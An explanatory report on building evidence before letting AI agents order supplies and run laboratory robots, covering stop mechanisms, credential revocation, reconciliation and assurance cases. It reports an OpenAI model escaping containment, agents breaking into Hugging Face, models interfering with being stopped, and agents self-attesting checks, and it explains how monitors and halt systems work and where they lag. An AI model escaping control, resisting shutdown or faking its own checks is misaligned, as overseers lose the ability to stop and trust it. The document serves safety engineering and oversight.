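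Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools. Their agent, ChemCrow, planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts (carbon-based molecules that speed up reactions). Even if these four syntheses were independent and the agent had made no other attempts, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

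Zhu and Cai treat both systems as evidence that agents can work within a restricted experimental setup. People chose the goals and tools and limited access to chemicals. A successful synthesis does not show that an agent can choose the right question to investigate.

A later study, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), repeated its trials on a real instrument. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a tiny probe across it, and an operator has to calibrate the probe, choose settings and interpret the image. The study tested four models on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, and counted a task as successful only if all three attempts succeeded.

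GPT-4o did best, with a 65% success rate, compared with 32.8% for GPT-3.5. It scored 88.3% on tasks that only required using documentation but 33.3% on those that only required analysing data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier tests of materials science questions, but it did notably worse than GPT-4o at the microscope. Mandal and colleagues reran Claude through the Model Context Protocol and got consistent results, so their original software framework probably did not cause the difference.

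The agents also sometimes departed from their instructions, an error the researchers call "sleepwalking". GPT-4o made this error in 5.7% of its 300 attempts and made coding errors in 21.7%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better. But the change in ranking is still a reason to test an agent on the instrument itself instead of choosing the one that answers the most questions correctly.

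*Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a system that runs microscopy at an imaging beamline, a station that uses intense X-rays to study materials. The model can direct the whole procedure, or a fixed program can run it and consult the model only at certain steps. A laboratory could use these modes as stages, starting with the fixed program and giving the model more control as clean runs accumulate.

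The August demonstrations of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard also included monitoring a DNA-copying reaction and improving a laboratory test. Zhu and Cai report that the agent sometimes asked a researcher whether to stop a procedure. To estimate a failure rate from these demonstrations, a laboratory would need to know how many runs the agents attempted and how many needed help.

### When a change sends an agent back a stage

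Trial results apply to the system that was tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that evidence cannot be assumed to remain valid after a material change to the robot, its tasks or its configuration.

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%, and the gap was 16 points on insurance tasks. Claude models improved, from 32.1% for Opus 4.6 to 66.5% for Opus 5. The microscope agents were also sensitive to minor differences in how researchers worded and formatted instructions.

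How far back to go depends on which earlier results the change could have invalidated:

| Change | What may no longer hold | Stage to return to |
|---|---|---|
| New model or rewritten prompt | Any result that depends on the agent's choices | Replay or simulation |
| New tool or wider permission | Limits on what the agent can reach | Replay, then running beside the live system |
| Redesigned supplier website | Correct reading of the item and total | Running beside the live system |
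| Thicker buffer or new pipette head | Accuracy of the volumes | Inert liquid |
| Longer unattended shifts | Nothing from the earlier stages | Same stage, expanded gradually |
| Repair after a failure | The fault, and anything the repair touched | Earliest stage that could have caught it |

A new model does not affect a fixed program that the agent has already written for the robot. The laboratory needs new trials only when the new model writes or edits a program.

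A repair should also restart the count of clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the original. A good record of past changes doesn't provide much protection either. By their formula, if all $n$ past changes have worked and the observer had no prior knowledge, the next one works with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After six successful model updates, the seventh would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing.

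The laboratory can re-test an updated agent without repeating every trial by running the old and new versions several times each on the same tasks and comparing them task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses such paired tests because an overall pass^k can hide changes in individual tasks. For example, an update that slightly improved 30 kinds of order but broke the buffer order would still raise the average.

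Research on how long evidence stays valid is thin. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Only 14 mainly concerned validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour. Medical regulators have gone further, with the US Food and Drug Administration issuing final guidance on change control plans for devices that use AI. In these plans, a manufacturer sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them before making them.

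Some changes happen without notice, for example when a provider updates a hosted model or a pipette seal wears. A short daily test can catch large declines. If the failure rate rises to 10%, at least one of 20 daily trials on a test copy will fail on 88% of days. If it rises only to 2%, this will happen on 33% of days, so the laboratory should add up results over several weeks instead of judging each day alone.

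## Emergency stops, revocation and recovery

A laboratory that lets a robot run overnight also needs a way to stop it. "Stop" can mean four different acts:

- Halting computation ends the model's run, so it generates no further proposals.
- Blocking actions makes the harness refuse whatever the agent proposes next.
- Withdrawing credentials makes services reject the agent's tokens, whoever presents them.
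- Reaching a safe state brings the environment into a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm.

The laboratory can complete any one of these and still lack the other three:

| Completed act | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Someone kills the model's process | An order that the agent scheduled for 18:00 goes out with a valid token, and a hotplate stays on |
| The harness blocks every call | The model keeps running, a subagent outside the harness uses its own copy of the token, and the hotplate stays on |
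| The laboratory withdraws the supplier token | The model keeps running, and the robot, which never needed that token, keeps dispensing |
| A technician parks the arm and turns off the hotplate | The model, which still has working credentials, sends a command to start again |

### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders distinguish ways of stopping by what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms:

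| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The arm follows its path to a halt |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | The arm halts, and its motors can hold it in place |

*Glossaries*, part of a robot arm's manual, describes how stops in categories 0 and 1 affect the arm's path. The quickest way to cut power is also the least predictable, because an arm that leaves its path could drag a pipette tip across the plate. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies, but category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. A machine can keep moving after its power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of its working area while it coasts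 to a halt.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers the emergency stop. A single human action must be enough to trigger it at any time and in every operating mode. The stop overrides all other functions but must not impair protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person. It stays in effect until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

The standard also says that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. The designer has to work them out in advance, including how fast each part brakes and what must stay on. A technician who wonders whether the button will make the robot drop a flask may hesitate too long. Managers of software agents often have a similar reason to hesitate, because killing an agent mid-payment may leave them unsure whether the payment went through.

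### How far the arm travels during a stop

Suppose an arm moving at speed $v$ continues at that speed for a reaction time $t_r$, then slows steadily to a halt over a braking time $t_b$. It travels

$$d = v\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_b.$$

At 250 mm per second, an arm that brakes steadily for half a second travels 62.5 mm, or about seven wells on a 96-well plate. If the controller spends most of that half-second reacting and then brakes abruptly, the distance approaches 125 mm. If a technician takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm travels another 250 mm in that time.

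Real stops can take longer. In the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a controlled stop in which the motors lose power after about one second. If the arm braked steadily for the whole second, it would travel 125 mm.

An emergency stop is too slow to protect a hand that is already near the arm, because someone has to notice the danger first. ISO 13850 treats it as an addition to other safeguards, never as a substitute for them. An interlock on the enclosure door can act sooner because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing. It still has to meet the condition in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* that detecting a hazard and responding to it must take less time than the hazard takes to become unrecoverable.

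Suppose the door is 400 mm from the arm. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in a quarter of a second, while the arm needs half a second to stop. A switch that cuts the power when the door opens would therefore not stop the arm before the hand could reach it. The laboratory could place the door at least 800 mm from the arm, or fit a lock that releases the door only after the arm has stopped.

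### Keeping the stop independent of the model

The same survey argues that force limits, collision reflexes, interlocks and brakes should work independently of the model, which should not be able to override them. It also recommends watchdogs, which are timers that trigger a stop when an expected signal does not arrive. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to stop them, which is another reason to keep stop controls out of the agent's reach.

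A robot's basic safety functions also have to be independent of the network. If the robot loses its connection or its authorization expires, it should lose the abilities that depend on them, but braking, balance and load support should keep working locally. The robot also needs to reserve enough power to reach a safe state. A mobile robot that accepts a job with just enough charge to finish it may not have enough left to put down its load if something goes wrong.

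### When cutting the power is dangerous

Stopping in place is usually safe for a liquid handler bolted to a bench, but it may be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a minimum-risk condition chosen for each robot and task, such as a controlled retreat or the safe unloading of an object.

A balancing robot falls over if its motors lose power, so it may have to sit down or reach a stable support before the power is cut. A gripper that needs electricity to stay closed will drop a flask if it loses power. A spring-loaded gripper will hold the flask, but it will also hold a trapped finger. ISO 13850 notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece with a magnet, may need to keep running during an emergency stop.

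Stopping all the equipment around a chemical reaction can make the reaction more dangerous, because it also stops the cooling. Without cooling, half a litre of a watery mixture that gives off heat at 50 watts warms by about 1.4 °C per minute, or 14 °C in ten minutes, and a warmer mixture usually reacts faster. The emergency stop should therefore close the reagent feed and halt the robot arm, but leave the cooling pump running.

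ISO 13850 lets designers assign each emergency stop button a span of control, the section of machinery it affects. In this laboratory, the span should exclude the cooling pump. The button also needs a clear label, or a technician may press it believing it turns everything off.

### What a killed process leaves behind

Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop, because it ends the activity immediately without an orderly finish. For the buffer order, it could leave four things behind:

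- A queued job will retry the purchase at 18:00, because it runs on a separate server.
- A token still lets anyone who holds a copy place orders.
- A subagent on another machine has not received any message to stop.
- A transaction is half finished, with the order placed but no courier booked.

A more controlled software stop would resemble category 1: the harness would refuse new work, wait a limited time for the current call to return, record the outcome and then end the process. Waiting is safer if the current call is an ordinary purchase, but not if it is sending confidential data to a stranger. The harness therefore needs both kinds of stop and a rule for choosing between them. A pause that keeps the agent's memory and credentials, like a category 2 stop, is useful when the manager wants to answer a question, but it leaves too much active for an emergency.

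Staff cannot withdraw credentials they do not know about. In slides on incident response at Amazon Web Services, Saul (2026) recommends listing an AI system's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. He also recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without breaking other work, and the consequences of doing nothing. In the laboratory, staff could withdraw the agent's access to a supplier without stopping a colleague's urgent order only if the agent had its own login.

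### Calls made before a token expires

Withdrawing a token may not take effect immediately. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they do not learn that its issuer has withdrawn it. Others ask the issuer from time to time and reuse the answer in between. If an agent makes $r$ calls per second, the number that can still succeed is about

$$N = r \cdot \min(t_x, t_c),$$

where $t_x$ is the time until the token expires and $t_c$ the time until the service next asks the issuer.

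Suppose the laboratory revokes a token ten minutes before it expires, and a subagent that is still running uses it to make one call every two seconds. A service that never checks with the issuer whether the token is still valid will accept another 300 calls. If the service checks every 30 seconds, it will accept at most about 15. Three subagents with copies of the token, each calling at the same rate, could make three times as many calls.

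The damage depends on what each call can do. If a server reserves money from a €200 budget before each purchase, at most one €184 order can succeed, however many the subagent sends. The budget does not limit reading, so the same 300 calls could copy 300 confidential stock records.

Checking every request with the issuer would remove the delay between revoking a token and blocking its use, but work would then stop whenever the issuer's server failed. Shorter token lifetimes have a similar drawback because the agent has to renew its token more often. A laboratory could check every payment with the issuer but accept a 30-second delay in revoking access to the supplier's public catalogue.

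### Compensation and reconciliation

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, but staff can compensate for some actions, for example by cancelling an order for a refund. If an agent has completed actions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k$, and action $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$, staff usually run the compensations in reverse:

$$C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Suppose the agent reserved €184, ordered the buffer and then booked a courier for €30 from a separate budget. The staff would cancel the courier, then the order, and then release the reserved money. If they released the money first, it could go to another purchase before the refund arrived.

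Compensation rarely restores the original state. If the courier charges €10 for the cancellation and the supplier charges €15, the laboratory loses €25. Some effects, such as the disclosure of a confidential plate plan, cannot be compensated. Cancellations can also time out like any other request, so they need the same protection against duplicates.

Before compensating, staff need to know what actually happened. Reconciliation means comparing the agent's log with the records that other parties hold and resolving the differences:

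| Agent's log | Outside record | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Order sent, no reply | The supplier lists an order for €184 | Treat the order as placed, then keep it or cancel it |
| Order sent, no reply | The supplier lists no order | Keep the money reserved and ask the supplier, since the record may appear late |
| No order | The supplier lists an order | Look for a subagent, a queued job or a colleague who placed it |
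| Courier cancelled | The driver has the bottles | Contact the driver directly |

Withdrawing every credential at once would block these steps, because staff need access to cancel an order or read its history. The laboratory can keep a separate recovery credential that allows reading and cancelling but not buying. The agent should never hold this credential, since it could also do harm by cancelling genuine orders.

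### OpenAI's failed shutdown and its 35-second halt

A stop mechanism can fail even when monitoring works. On 20 September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

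OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as runs that gave them tools. According to TechSpot, it planned to resume after validating its fixes and completing further adversarial tests, which try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In November, the company described a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

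1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

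The whole halt process takes at most 35 seconds. The delay, much like the one in withdrawing a token, comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use separate controls.

The 35 seconds run from the decision to stop, so they exclude the time needed to detect a problem. With September's timings, an automatic halt would have ended the run within about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Faster detection would make much more difference than removing the remaining 35 seconds, because an agent making one call every two seconds could make up to 17 calls in 35 seconds but 450 in 15 minutes.

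Control Room halts computation, but refusing the next request for output does not recall a command that the harness has already sent or revoke a token that the agent has passed to someone else. Isolation reduces the number of such commands and tokens. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

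If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default. This suits a training job, which can usually wait, but a robot holding a hot flask would need a local controller that puts the flask down when the model's output stops.

### Nvidia's quarantine platform

Other companies advertise much faster stops. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) describes a combination of hardware and software, with more than 100 industry partners, that Nvidia claims can quarantine agents "in milliseconds".

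In ten milliseconds, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels only 2.5 mm. But isolating the agent would not brake the arm, which would keep moving until its own controller stopped it. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know whether Nvidia counts the ten milliseconds from the harmful action, the alert or the order to stop, and what quarantine does to subagents and to tokens that work on other companies' servers.

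### US guidance and European law

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

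The guidance covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Moving physical equipment or making a payment without authorization can count. Actions caused by prompt injection do not, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The person at the stop button may not yet know the cause, so a laboratory should use the same stop procedure in both cases.

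Three of the recommendations bear directly on stopping:

- Organisations should write a control policy that specifies the response to each defined scenario, and build software that enforces it automatically.
- They should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly.
- They should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The September failure shows why drills matter. The monitoring worked and a person responded, but the automatic shutdown failed. Testing the alarm and the shutdown separately could miss a broken connection between them. A laboratory could start a harmless test job, trigger a real alert and measure how long the model, its subagents and its tokens take to stop working.

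*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. The agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executive involvement suits restarts better than emergency stops, which should not wait for a meeting.

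The European Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. ISO (2015), the European edition of the emergency stop standard, helps manufacturers show that they comply. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to give the people overseeing those systems a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The provision does not mention withdrawing credentials. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and an agent that only orders laboratory supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

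### Stopping the laboratory job at 13:30

Suppose a technician discovers at 13:30 that the agent has been using the wrong buffer. The robot is filling a plate from the last bottle in stock, a courier is bringing two more, and other parts of the job are still running. Each environment needs a different first step:

| Environment | Situation at 13:30 | First step | What the stop cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
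| Software tools | A reorder is waiting to run at 18:00 | Block new orders, withdraw the token and delete the queued job | Disclosure of records the agent has already sent out |
| Live screen | A payment page is loading | End the login session on the supplier's server, then check the order history | A payment the supplier has received |
| Hired person | The driver has the bottles | Phone the driver and name a destination | The driver's time, and anything the driver has read |
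| Simulated world | A dry run has reached well 60 | Save the state and end the run | Nothing outside the simulator, if it is isolated |
| Robot | The tip is full and half the plate is done | Let the controller empty the tip into a waste container and park the arm | The liquid already in the wells |

Closing the browser window would not be enough, because the login session can remain valid on the supplier's server. The wrong buffer is harmless on the plate, so the robot can take a few seconds to empty its tip before stopping, which avoids a spill. If someone's hand were in the way, the technician should press the emergency stop and accept the spill.

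The hired driver is the hardest to stop. Until the collection at 13:10, the laboratory could have cancelled the collection code, and the supplier would have refused to hand over the bottles. By 13:30, the driver already has the bottles, so cancelling the code has no effect. The courier company's agent can mark the job as cancelled, but the driver may not hear about it and should not read messages while driving.

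"Stop" would also be a poor instruction, because if the driver parked on a warm afternoon and waited, the buffer could spoil before the supplier could take it back. The driver needs a destination, such as the supplier's cold room, and an assurance of payment for the extra trip. The laboratory should agree on these terms when it books the courier, because a driver who would lose the fee has reason to ignore a cancellation.

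### Starting again

Resetting an emergency stop should permit a restart but not trigger one, as ISO 13850 requires for machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a robot should resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the robot's authority. It also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because repeated attempts can add wear and delay. After its September incident, OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with changes to the training.

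An agent that resumes from its old memory may act on facts that are no longer true. Before the laboratory's agent resumes, the harness should give it the reconciled order records, a current stock count and a new token. The agent should then propose a new plan instead of continuing the old one.

The plate poses a similar problem even when the buffer is correct. Suppose a power cut stops the robot while it is filling well 46, and the log shows 45 completed wells. Restarting the program from the beginning would double the volume in those 45 wells. Continuing from well 46 might overfill it, and skipping to well 47 might leave well 46 short. The technician could measure well 46 and top it up by hand, but if the plate contains no samples and costs €10, throwing it away is cheaper.

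## Does wider access require stronger evidence?

Suppose the laboratory's agent has ordered buffer correctly for six months, and the manager is thinking of letting it run the robot overnight. The order history shows that the agent can choose the right item and keep to a budget, but it contains nothing about how accurately the robot fills a well. The case for asking for new evidence rests on four premises:

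1. Errors that are harder to notice or undo cause more expected harm.
2. Evidence from one environment supports a claim about another only where the relevant conditions match.
3. Controls that work in one environment may not exist in another.
4. A delegator should grant authority only if the evidence shows that the expected harm is acceptable.

If all four hold, the manager should widen the agent's authority only with evidence from the environment concerned.

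Zhu and Cai defend a version of this conclusion under the name "justified delegation", which they define as the largest class of tasks for which a system can show adequate competence, respect for a bounded authorization, evidence of its results and side effects, and a return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. By this definition, a narrow agent with strong evidence may deserve wide use, while a more capable agent may deserve less authority if its actions are hard to check. Zhu and Cai offer this as a heuristic for judging when to extend authority, not as a measured law, a benchmark or a certificate.

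### Bank transfers and robots that move water

An agent with access to a bank's API can do far more damage than a robot practising with water, even though spilled water can't be put back in the well. Ranking the two by how easily their errors can be noticed and undone therefore seems to put them in the wrong order.

It leaves out the size of the loss. Let $L$ be the loss from an error that nobody corrects, $d$ the probability that someone notices in time, and $r$ the share of the loss they can then recover. The expected harm from one error is

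$$H = L\,(1 - d\,r).$$

If the manager will accept an average loss of €1 per action, the tolerable error rate is €1 divided by $H$. With some invented figures:

| Action | $L$ | $d$ | $r$ | Harm per error | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dispenses practice water | €10 | 50% | 0% | €10 | 10% |
| Agent orders buffer | €184 | 90% | 90% | €35 | 2.9% |
| Robot dispenses irreplaceable samples | €5,000 | 50% | 0% | €5,000 | 0.02% |
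| Agent makes a bank transfer | €20,000 | 90% | 20% | €16,400 | 0.006% |

The bank transfer needs the strongest evidence, so the objection refutes any rule that robots always need more evidence than software. The premise still holds when the losses are equal. If the bank could recover 90% of a mistaken transfer, the harm per error would fall from €16,400 to €3,800.

The manager therefore has to classify actions rather than environments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action, graded by consequence and by how hard each is to undo. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, opening a ticket is reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. This list is easier to apply than the formula, because few laboratories know $d$ or $r$. But it puts reading in the lowest class, for actions with no side effects, even though reading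 confidential data can lead to a leak.

### How much competence transfers

A more capable model may remain competent in new environments. If a model had prepared plates reliably in all of 20 different laboratories, the manager would have good reason to expect success in the next one. With no other knowledge, the probability of success there would be 21/22, or about 95%. The premise about matching conditions is therefore too strong if it means that only local evidence counts.

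But a 5% chance that the robot is unreliable in this laboratory may be too high for irreplaceable samples. Some kinds of competence also transfer better than others. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, knowledge of what a task means may carry over between robots, while payload, braking, contact forces and safety thresholds depend on the machine. A better model may interpret "fill the plate gently" correctly on any robot but still lack data on how far this arm travels before it stops.

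Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, give a rule for deciding which old evidence still counts. Take a piece of evidence $e$ that supports a claim $\varphi$ in context $c_1$. List the conditions $R(e,\varphi)$ that the support depends on. The evidence still supports the claim in a new context $c_2$ if

$$\text{every condition in } R(e,\varphi) \text{ also holds in } c_2.$$

Evidence that depends on a condition does not count until someone confirms that the condition holds. Evidence for wider access can also support narrower access, but not the reverse. For example, tests of an agent that can only read reports do not justify giving it permission to delete them.

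Writing a complete list of conditions is difficult. Cho and Gupta imagine a backup test that checks whether a file exists and whether its checksum, a short code computed from its contents, is correct. A database upgrade leaves both conditions true but makes the file impossible to restore. The old evidence still passes the rule because nobody listed restoration as a condition. Cho and Gupta accept that their argument depends mostly on the list being complete, and that even evidence which passes the rule does not prove the claim true.

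### One harness for every environment

If controls differ between environments, a company could build one good harness and send every action through it, whether the agent is buying buffer or running a robot.

Hsu and colleagues develop this idea for banks that build many agents on one platform. The platform has its own assurance record, which specifies the most that any agent on it can do. Each agent inherits that record by reference, so an independent assessor has to test the shared controls only once, which would save a lot of work. The approach shows that evidence about a shared component can properly support claims in several environments.

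The saving has limits. The platform's record covers only containment, not the quality of any agent's work. The platform's list of tools must also be closed, and a supplier's live website is open-ended. A fault in the platform undermines the record of every agent on it at once.

A harness can also block an action more easily than it can make one happen. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that requires a diagnostic test after every repair. A gate that only accepts or rejects calls cannot enforce this rule, because rejecting calls does not run the test. In the laboratory, the harness can refuse to start the robot, but the robot's own controller has to sense the force on the arm, and the hired driver has to keep the bottles cold. A shared harness therefore reduces the new evidence each environment needs but does not eliminate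 it.

### What waiting for evidence costs

Strict standards can leave a worse process in place. Suppose a technician who fills plates by hand spoils 4% of them. A robot has prepared 60 plates without spoiling any, which rules out a spoilage rate above 5% but suggests a rate of about 1.6%. If the manager requires evidence that rules out a rate above 1%, the robot must prepare 239 more test plates without spoiling any. If the technician fills 239 real plates in the meantime, about ten will spoil, compared with about four if the robot had filled them.

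*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes arguments of this kind, which aim to show that an AI system is no worse than the process it replaces. That seems a fairer test than perfection, but it has two weaknesses. First, the laboratory may never have measured the technician's error rate. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Second, even if the average error rates are equal, the pattern of failure can differ, since a technician usually spoils one plate at a time while a bad calibration can spoil a whole night's work.

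Limiting exposure to a few replaceable plates a night addresses much of the objection, because it brings some of the benefit early and produces more evidence. The arrangement may still be unfair, however low the error rate, because the manager gains from a faster start while a colleague who shares the bench bears some of the risk without having agreed to it.

The more harm an action could do, the stronger the evidence for allowing it should be. Results from other environments count to the extent that someone can show the relevant conditions match. Where conditions do not match, new evidence is needed from the environment in which the agent will operate.

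### An assurance case for the robot

An assurance case is a practical way to apply this conclusion, because it records the evidence for each claim and the argument for why that evidence supports it. Lee and colleagues describe this structure for safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Many current cases also list defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the argument if true.

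For the laboratory, the main claim could be: "For the next 30 days, running program version 7 overnight with BUF-1X and the current pipette head, the robot will spoil fewer than 5% of plates, and its door switch will fail in fewer than one opening in 1,000." Four subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong volumes spoil few plates | 120 plates, all with correct volumes | The plate reader measures accurately | The reader's lamp has drifted |
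| Contamination spoils few plates | 150 plates with alternating dyed and clear wells; no dye in any clear well | Dye spreads as the real samples would | A sample sticks to the tip and the dye does not |
| Opening the door stops the arm | 3,000 door openings, all of which stopped it | Staff leave the switch connected | Someone has bypassed the switch for cleaning |
| The robot runs only version 7 | The controller refused every altered program in a test | The agent cannot edit the list of approved programs | The agent has a maintenance password |

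The argument has to show that the subclaims together establish the main claim. Huang gives a rule for this that does not require failures to be independent: add the upper bounds on the risks, and also add the chances that each bound is wrong. The trials show, with 95% confidence in each bound, that wrong volumes spoil at most 2.5% of plates and that contamination spoils at most 2%. Together they spoil at most 4.5%, but the laboratory can be only 90% confident of that. To get back to 95%, it could require 97.5% confidence in each bound. The same trials then give bounds of about 3.0% and 2.4%, which add up to more than the 5% in the claim, so the laboratory needs either more plates or a weaker claim.

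Suppose a technician discovers on day 12 that the plate reader has been reading 6% too high. A well that seemed to hold 100 microlitres held about 94, which is outside the 5% tolerance. The evidence on volumes is no longer valid, but the evidence on the door is unaffected. The manager should suspend the overnight runs while the technician corrects the old readings and measures new plates. If the volumes are still within tolerance, the case is valid again. Otherwise the manager has to either withdraw the claim, or correct the program and repeat the trials.

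Real cases are much larger than this one. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses an industrial case with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control, and another with 506 elements for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider.

Outside reviewers can find gaps in a safety case that its writers missed. Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the main claim was broader than its support. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the reasoning covered only harm through scheming in one kind of internal deployment.

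The reviewers also questioned the argument that the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. A deployment can partly supply what a model lacks, for instance by placing the relevant information in its context. So evidence that a model cannot do something, like evidence that it can, may not apply in a different deployment.

### What the supplier's website could reuse

The manager might want to reuse the robot's case to justify letting the same agent buy supplies without confirmation. Cho and Gupta's rule sorts its parts like this:

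| Part of the robot's case | Reusable for the website? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of claims, evidence and defeaters | Yes | It is a form to fill in, not evidence |
| Tests showing that the agent cannot edit the harness's log | Yes, if the harness is unchanged and records every browser action | The same software keeps the log |
| Tests showing that staff respond to an alert within five minutes | Unknown | The same staff may respond differently to a purchase alert |
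| The check that only version 7 runs | No | The agent chooses its clicks as it goes, so there is no fixed program to compare |
| The clean plates | No | Correct volumes say nothing about correct orders |
| The door tests | No | A card limit is the nearest equivalent and needs tests of its own |

The website's case would also need subclaims that the robot's case lacks, such as resistance to planted instructions and correct handling of a payment that times out.

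Sorting evidence also costs money. Cho and Gupta imagine an agent that checks invoices and has passed 12 tests, three of which depend on a tax calculator. When the calculator changes, the company can repeat only those three. If each test costs $k$ and working out the dependencies costs $h$, the company saves $9k - h$. At €50 a test, a €300 analysis leaves a saving of €150, but a €600 analysis costs more than repeating everything. The company might still need to test the process from end to end. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they say an existing method with the same map of dependencies might work equally well.

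### Evidence tied to one deployment

Huang tested his ledger, which records what evidence supports each requirement, on records of 456 customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the telecom part of tau2-bench. In 30 runs, the agent violated company policy by restoring a phone line after seeing that the contract had ended. The benchmark passed 22 of those 30 runs.

Huang then replayed the records through a gate that checks the contract before each restoration, and the gate rejected all 30 calls. The system with the gate cannot break this rule if every restoration call must pass through the gate and the gate checks the same data the call will use. The ledger still lists the rule as broken for the system without the gate.

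The study also does not count the older results on other rules as evidence for the gated system, because adding the gate changed the system and nobody had observed what the agent does after a refusal. The agent might apologise to the customer or try another tool. Adding a safeguard can therefore make one claim certain but require new tests for others. The study used an older model and simplified versions of several checking methods, so it is a better test of how to keep track of evidence than of the methods themselves.

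Hsu and colleagues also tie each assurance record to a single deployment, meaning a particular model, harness, set of tools, set of credentials and environment. A record can reach one of three levels. At the lowest, the institution describes the agent from its own documents. At the second, the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. In their two worked examples, the record expires after a month or after any material change, whichever comes first. The proposal was still a working draft in September 2026, and the planned pilots at financial institutions had not started.

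### Evidence that the agent controls

An assurance case can look complete even if the agent supplied the evidence. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls a check self-attested if the subject being checked controls the value that the check reads. Such checks are provably unsound because a subject that lacks the required property can report a passing value and be approved.

The paper reports finding checks of this kind in a real system. In the laboratory, the agent might write "calibration: passed" in the run file, and the harness might read that line before starting the robot. Requiring the line would not help, because the agent already writes it. The harness has to read the calibration record from the instrument, which the agent cannot write to.

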